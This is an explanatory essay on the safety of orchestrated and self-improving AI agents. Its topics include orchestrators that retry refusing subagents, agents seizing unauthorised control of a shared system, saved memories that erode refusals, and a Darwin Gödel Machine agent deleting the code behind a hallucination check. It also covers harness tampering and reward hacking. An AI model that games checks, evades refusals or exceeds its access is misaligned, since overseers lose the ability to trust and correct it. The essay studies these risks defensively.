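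Replaceable subagents also make refusals less effective. Suppose that an orchestrator issues a harmful instruction that a subagent refuses 95% of the time. If the orchestrator starts a new subagent after each refusal, and the refusals are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty subagents complies is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Using different models makes this problem worse. If every copy of a model refuses the same instruction, the orchestrator gains nothing by trying another copy, but if it can try other models, it may find one that complies. Variety therefore makes the system safer if one refusal is enough to stop the work, but more dangerous if the orchestrator needs only one subagent to comply. A scaffold can address this by pausing the run at the first refusal and asking a person.

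Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. By the test he gave in London (being directed toward goals, planning and interacting with the world), the contracts team is arguably already a modest agent, though it stops after checking forty contracts. The version that has to keep the company compliant from now on would have an open-ended goal, a way to contact suppliers and a supply of new subagents. It could still run on the same models and divide the work in the same way, so inspecting the parts one at a time would not reveal the difference.

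Drexler expects perverse interactions between services to be routine and researchers to know them well from experience, instead of meeting a dangerous agent without warning. The ExploitGym incident partly fits this expectation. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. OpenAI had paused some tests in early July, after agents gained unauthorised control of a shared system. But this experience did not prevent the attack a few days later.

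*Distributional AGI Safety* takes the possibility of a collective agent more seriously. It cites Drexler's model as a precedent, but warns that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper compares such groups to corporations, which can have aims different from their members'. General intelligence could emerge gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, and people might not notice.

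In one of the paper's examples, an orchestrator produces a financial report. It has one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, and then combines the results. The team can do something that none of its members can do alone, but this collective ability is different from a collective goal. The contracts team is the reverse case, since the large model could have read all forty contracts itself, but the team still acts on one plan.

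Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest monitoring for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Such monitoring might detect a growing network of long-lived agents, but it could easily miss an orchestrator that replaces all its subagents every few minutes, because no cluster would last long enough to look stable.

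The paper's proposals on identity would help more here. Every agent, including any that other agents create, would have a permanent identifier linked to a legal owner. If the records also showed which request each subagent served, a monitor could follow a goal from one short-lived subagent to the next. It could then detect if subagents were still starting work on the contracts after the lawyer had received the list.

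## Changes that outlast the task

By the time every subagent on the contracts job has stopped, the orchestrator may have saved a note, kept the script or changed the program that will start the next run. These lasting changes are relevant to Drexler's stability premise, that a service does not change as it works.

### A fixed product and a separate upgrade

Drexler writes that each released version of an AI system can be "a fixed, stable software object". To improve the system, a central development service uses records sent back by the copies in use to produce a new version, which developers test before it replaces the old one. Drexler expects this to give better results than self-modification in many practical applications, and he thinks it would be a mistake to treat self-modification as the default way for systems to improve.

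Pooling experience also spreads the harm from errors across users. If 10,000 companies run the same contracts system, and the developer corrects each new kind of error as soon as one company encounters it, a given company has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that company.

Run-time composition doesn't have to conflict with this. In the original contracts job, the subagents disappear and the weights stay the same. But many agents now save things as they work, often with no central developer and no test in between.

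### What a run can leave behind

The table shows what a contracts run might save, starting with the change that has the narrowest effect.

| What the run saves | Example | What later runs inherit | Where a test could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | "Amendments are in a second folder" | Information and advice, whenever the scaffold adds the note to the context | Before the system stores the note, or when a run retrieves it |
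| Skills and subagent definitions | The script, or the contract reader's instruction | A ready-made component | Before it enters the library, and again before a new kind of job |
| A rewritten scaffold | Code that skips the reconciler when the readers agree | New rules for every run, possibly including its checks and permissions | On a separate copy, before it replaces the old version |
| New weights | A model trained on past reports | Different responses in every job and every role | Before the new model goes into use |

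A saved fault can do far more damage than a fault in a single run. Suppose that each job has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault. If the company discards everything after each job, 1,000 jobs will include about one faulty job. If the system saves every change and all later jobs inherit it, job number *k* is sound only if no fault has appeared so far:

chance that job *k* is sound = 0.999ᵏ

Over 1,000 jobs, the chances of failure add up to about 368 faulty jobs. A check that stopped 90% of faulty changes from being saved would reduce this to about 49, and restoring the original state after every 50 jobs, without any check, would reduce it to about 25. Real faults spread less than this, since a bad note about leases does no harm in a job about supplier contracts, but the example shows why a saved change needs more care than a temporary one.

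### Notes and skills that made agents less safe

Saved notes can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, even though they look like the least dangerous thing to save. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of software repairs and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context and its model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

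*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in agents that did simulated household tasks, although their memory came only from harmless work. Their safety fell sharply at first and never returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, it continued to fall.

The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, so a test at round 40 would have found nothing wrong. In the ten rounds before round 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it connected refunds with high ratings.

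In a larger experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, so that a harmful shortcut had earned good ratings. The models they tested took such shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, and never took them without the memories. An instruction to treat memories only as references reduced the figure to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the misleading memories, these numbers measure how strongly such a memory can influence a model, not how often an agent would acquire one by itself.

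Notes can also decay. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes how facts blur when an agent repeatedly summarises what it has stored, how a clumsy workaround can become a habit, and how biases in memory can lead an agent to drift from its original instructions. In the contracts system, an agent might shorten "two of forty contracts had amendments" to "amendments are rare" and then to "ignore amendments".

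A saved skill is easier to examine than notes, because it has a definite input and output. But testing the skill alone can miss the ways a model might use it unsafely. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the model to write a tool, such as one that unpacks a compressed file into a folder. The second was similar but contained a security risk, such as a compressed file built to write outside that folder. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the second tasks the tool itself was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the model used it without a necessary precaution. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well write safer tools, but a sound tool can still be used unsafely.

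A skill that once worked can also start giving wrong results because the environment or the goal has changed, as described in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. A library built to reuse skills with little effort does not retest them before each use. If the law later shortened the payment period to twenty days, a saved legal checker whose instruction contains the old rule would still approve thirty.

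### How a system rewrites its own scaffold

Notes and skills give later runs more to work with, while a new scaffold changes the rules those runs follow. Early research on automatic scaffold design kept the builder fixed. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write new agents as short programs. The meta agent read an archive of earlier designs and their scores, described a new idea, wrote the code and reviewed it twice for novelty. The system then tested the new agent and added it to the archive with its score. The resulting agents outperformed human-designed ones, by 14.4% on one set of mathematics problems. The meta agent never worked on itself, so it was a development service much as Drexler had imagined it.

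The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the builder and the product. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

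1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

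A weak agent that is kept can still lead to a better one. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's success rate on software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. It had better tools for editing files, and it made several attempts at a task and picked the best. When the researchers kept the original agent as the builder throughout, progress soon slowed, so part of the gain came from better builders.

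This is closer to Drexler's upgrades than the name "self-modification" suggests. The parent stays unchanged in the archive, and the child is a separate version that is tested before it can produce anything. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. Other systems leave no time to test a change before using it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of these, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while using them on a task.

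Selecting for performance can also produce a less safe design. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls, to improve a coding system over 20 rounds. The winning arrangement generated three answers and picked one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this design looks harmless. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, which are more harmful when the request is for malicious software.

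### Changes that fool the test

In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault. When its context grew long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program and that all the tests had passed, although it had run nothing. The scaffold recorded special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and the researchers treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign that it had made up the tool use. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications because it had removed the code that recorded the markers, so the check could not detect any. It did this even though the researchers had hidden the checking functions and told the agents to leave the markers alone. Another agent legitimately scored 1.67, so a rule that kept only the highest score would have selected the agent that disabled the check.

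In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in the published records of several systems. They count an edit as tampering, regardless of intent, if it makes results look better without improving the agent or breaks a requirement such as keeping complete records or staying within permissions. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, found at least one such edit in 18.3% of AFlow's rounds, 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 84.6% of those from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*.

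These rates are probably too high. In a trial with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contains ten harmless edits and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%

The planted harmless edits resembled the bad ones, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. However, the researchers checked only a sample of the real findings by hand. The definition also covers much more than cheating, which helps explain why Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their main runs.

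More optimisation can make gaming more common. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents worked step by step to improve code for a task, while their own scaffolds stayed the same. The measured score rose without any real gain in 26.4% of cases after ten steps and 57.8% after a hundred.

A system called AIDE² had a better result, perhaps because of how it graded its agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run at the company Weco AI, in which a builder proposed 99 rewrites of an agent that does AI research. Each rewritten agent worked on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget and saw only the public scores. The system then graded the agent on separate data hidden from it, and accepted the rewrite only if this grade beat the best so far. It accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703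 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

On programming tasks from outside the run, reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure, fell from 55% of cases for the first agent to 32% for the last. There were only 38 cases, so the drop amounts to about nine, and Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused it. They also find the final agent hard to interpret. One of its new safeguards, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, never changed a choice.

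### How much of the builder can change

In AIDE²'s main run, the builder was a fixed agent that people had written. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents as the builder, in three runs of 50 steps, and compared it with the original. The average final grades, 0.780 and 0.782, were too close to tell whether a better researcher is also a better builder.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further in merging the two roles by putting the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program, which can rewrite all of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure still guides each parent's choice of what to improve. Building another system to improve that procedure would lead to the regress that Drexler avoided by letting development services work on one another.

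The approach also worked outside programming. The median score for predicting whether conferences would accept unseen research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, though the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers kept the original builder, the median stayed at 0. The improved builders had added lasting memory and performance tracking, which also helped with a new task, grading mathematics solutions.

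The four systems differ in how much they can rewrite:

| System | What it can rewrite | What people keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* | The agents it produces | The builder and the tests |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent that is both builder and product | The procedure for proposing changes, the choice of parents and the tests |
| *Hyperagents* | The builder, the product and the procedure for proposing changes | The choice of parents in the main experiments, and the tests |
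| AIDE², main run | The research agent | The builder, the rule for accepting changes and the hidden grading |

People kept control of the tests in all four. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change the tests too.

### AI research inside laboratories

New weights are the most far-reaching change a system can save, and a model can help produce them from its own work. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models set for themselves. The models' safety declined gradually during training. In a separate trial, extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

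Large AI companies are the closest match to Drexler's original idea, in which AI services take over the tasks of AI research one by one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held with researchers from these companies and others. The companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and each generation took on work that had previously needed people. Most of this work was engineering, such as writing code and finding bugs. One employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Companies also used models on a huge scale to filter training data, help with safety training and grade answers.

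Some participants expected a high degree of automation soon, while others expected progress to level off well before that point. Toner and colleagues add that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. The technology has advanced since the workshop. By September 2026, AIDE² could outdo two years of human work on one kind of research software in eight days, at least by its own hidden grade. It also matched or beat the human version on four outside tests.

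Builders and released products are only partly separate in these companies. A company trains a new model in a separate project and decides when to release it, as Drexler expected. But the builder is often an early version of the next product, because researchers often start using a new model before the public can. Tests finished just before release may come too late for some purposes, since the model may already have written code or graded answers for its successor. Internal use needs its own tests and limits, and Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to move internal agents to stronger containment suggests that its earlier limits were not enough.

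A model that helps to train its successor could also pass on its blind spots. Suppose a model treats "thirty days" as compliant regardless of when the period starts, and it grades the next model's legal training exercises. It will reward the next model for the same mistake. If it also grades the tests before release, it will miss the mistake there too. Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as automation grows, because research will produce less material that people can read and leave them less time to read it.

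### Testing and withdrawing what a system saves

Saving changes could make composed systems safer because people can then examine them. Nobody has time to examine a contract reader that exists for two minutes. If the system saves it, an engineer can read its instruction, test it on contracts with known answers, label it as a new version, and go back to the old one if something goes wrong. This work is worthwhile when the service is used repeatedly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for example, records every change and its parent, and AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 proposals.

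This works best for skills and scaffolds. It is harder to do for notes, because an agent may save one after every job, and several notes that are harmless on their own may cause harm together. Regularly restoring the agent's original state may be a better safeguard for notes, though the agent would also forget useful things, such as where the amendments are.

Withdrawing a change is also difficult because deleting a faulty version does not delete what it helped to make. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, Wang and colleagues found suspicious edits from the first ten rounds that were still active in the final agents, 80 to 100 rounds later. The final agents carried an average of 3.5 such edits in the first system and 5.2 in the second. To remove an edit from round eight, somebody would have to check everything built on it. A company also cannot take back the letters it has already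 sent to suppliers on the advice of a faulty contract reader.

The case for saving changes depends most on the assumption that the changes cannot affect the test. Drexler says that the distinctions between a developer, a training system and its product offer ways to keep control, but he concedes that "levels can be collapsed" and that the distinctions rule out neither accidents nor abuse. The agent that deleted the markers collapsed two levels with a small edit to its own code. In a more benign case, one of AIDE²'s scoring scripts counted every test as failed if a single one crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues rightly present the patch as a repair, but an agent that can repair a scoring script may also be able to rig it.

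A company that lets its contracts system improve itself should therefore keep the tests, the archive and the ability to restore an old version where the system cannot change them. File permissions can provide most of this protection for a scaffold, but they are not enough in a laboratory where models build the practice environments and grade the answers, because the model can influence the tests without editing any files. Such a laboratory also needs some tests whose answers come from people or a program like Lean, rather than from related models.
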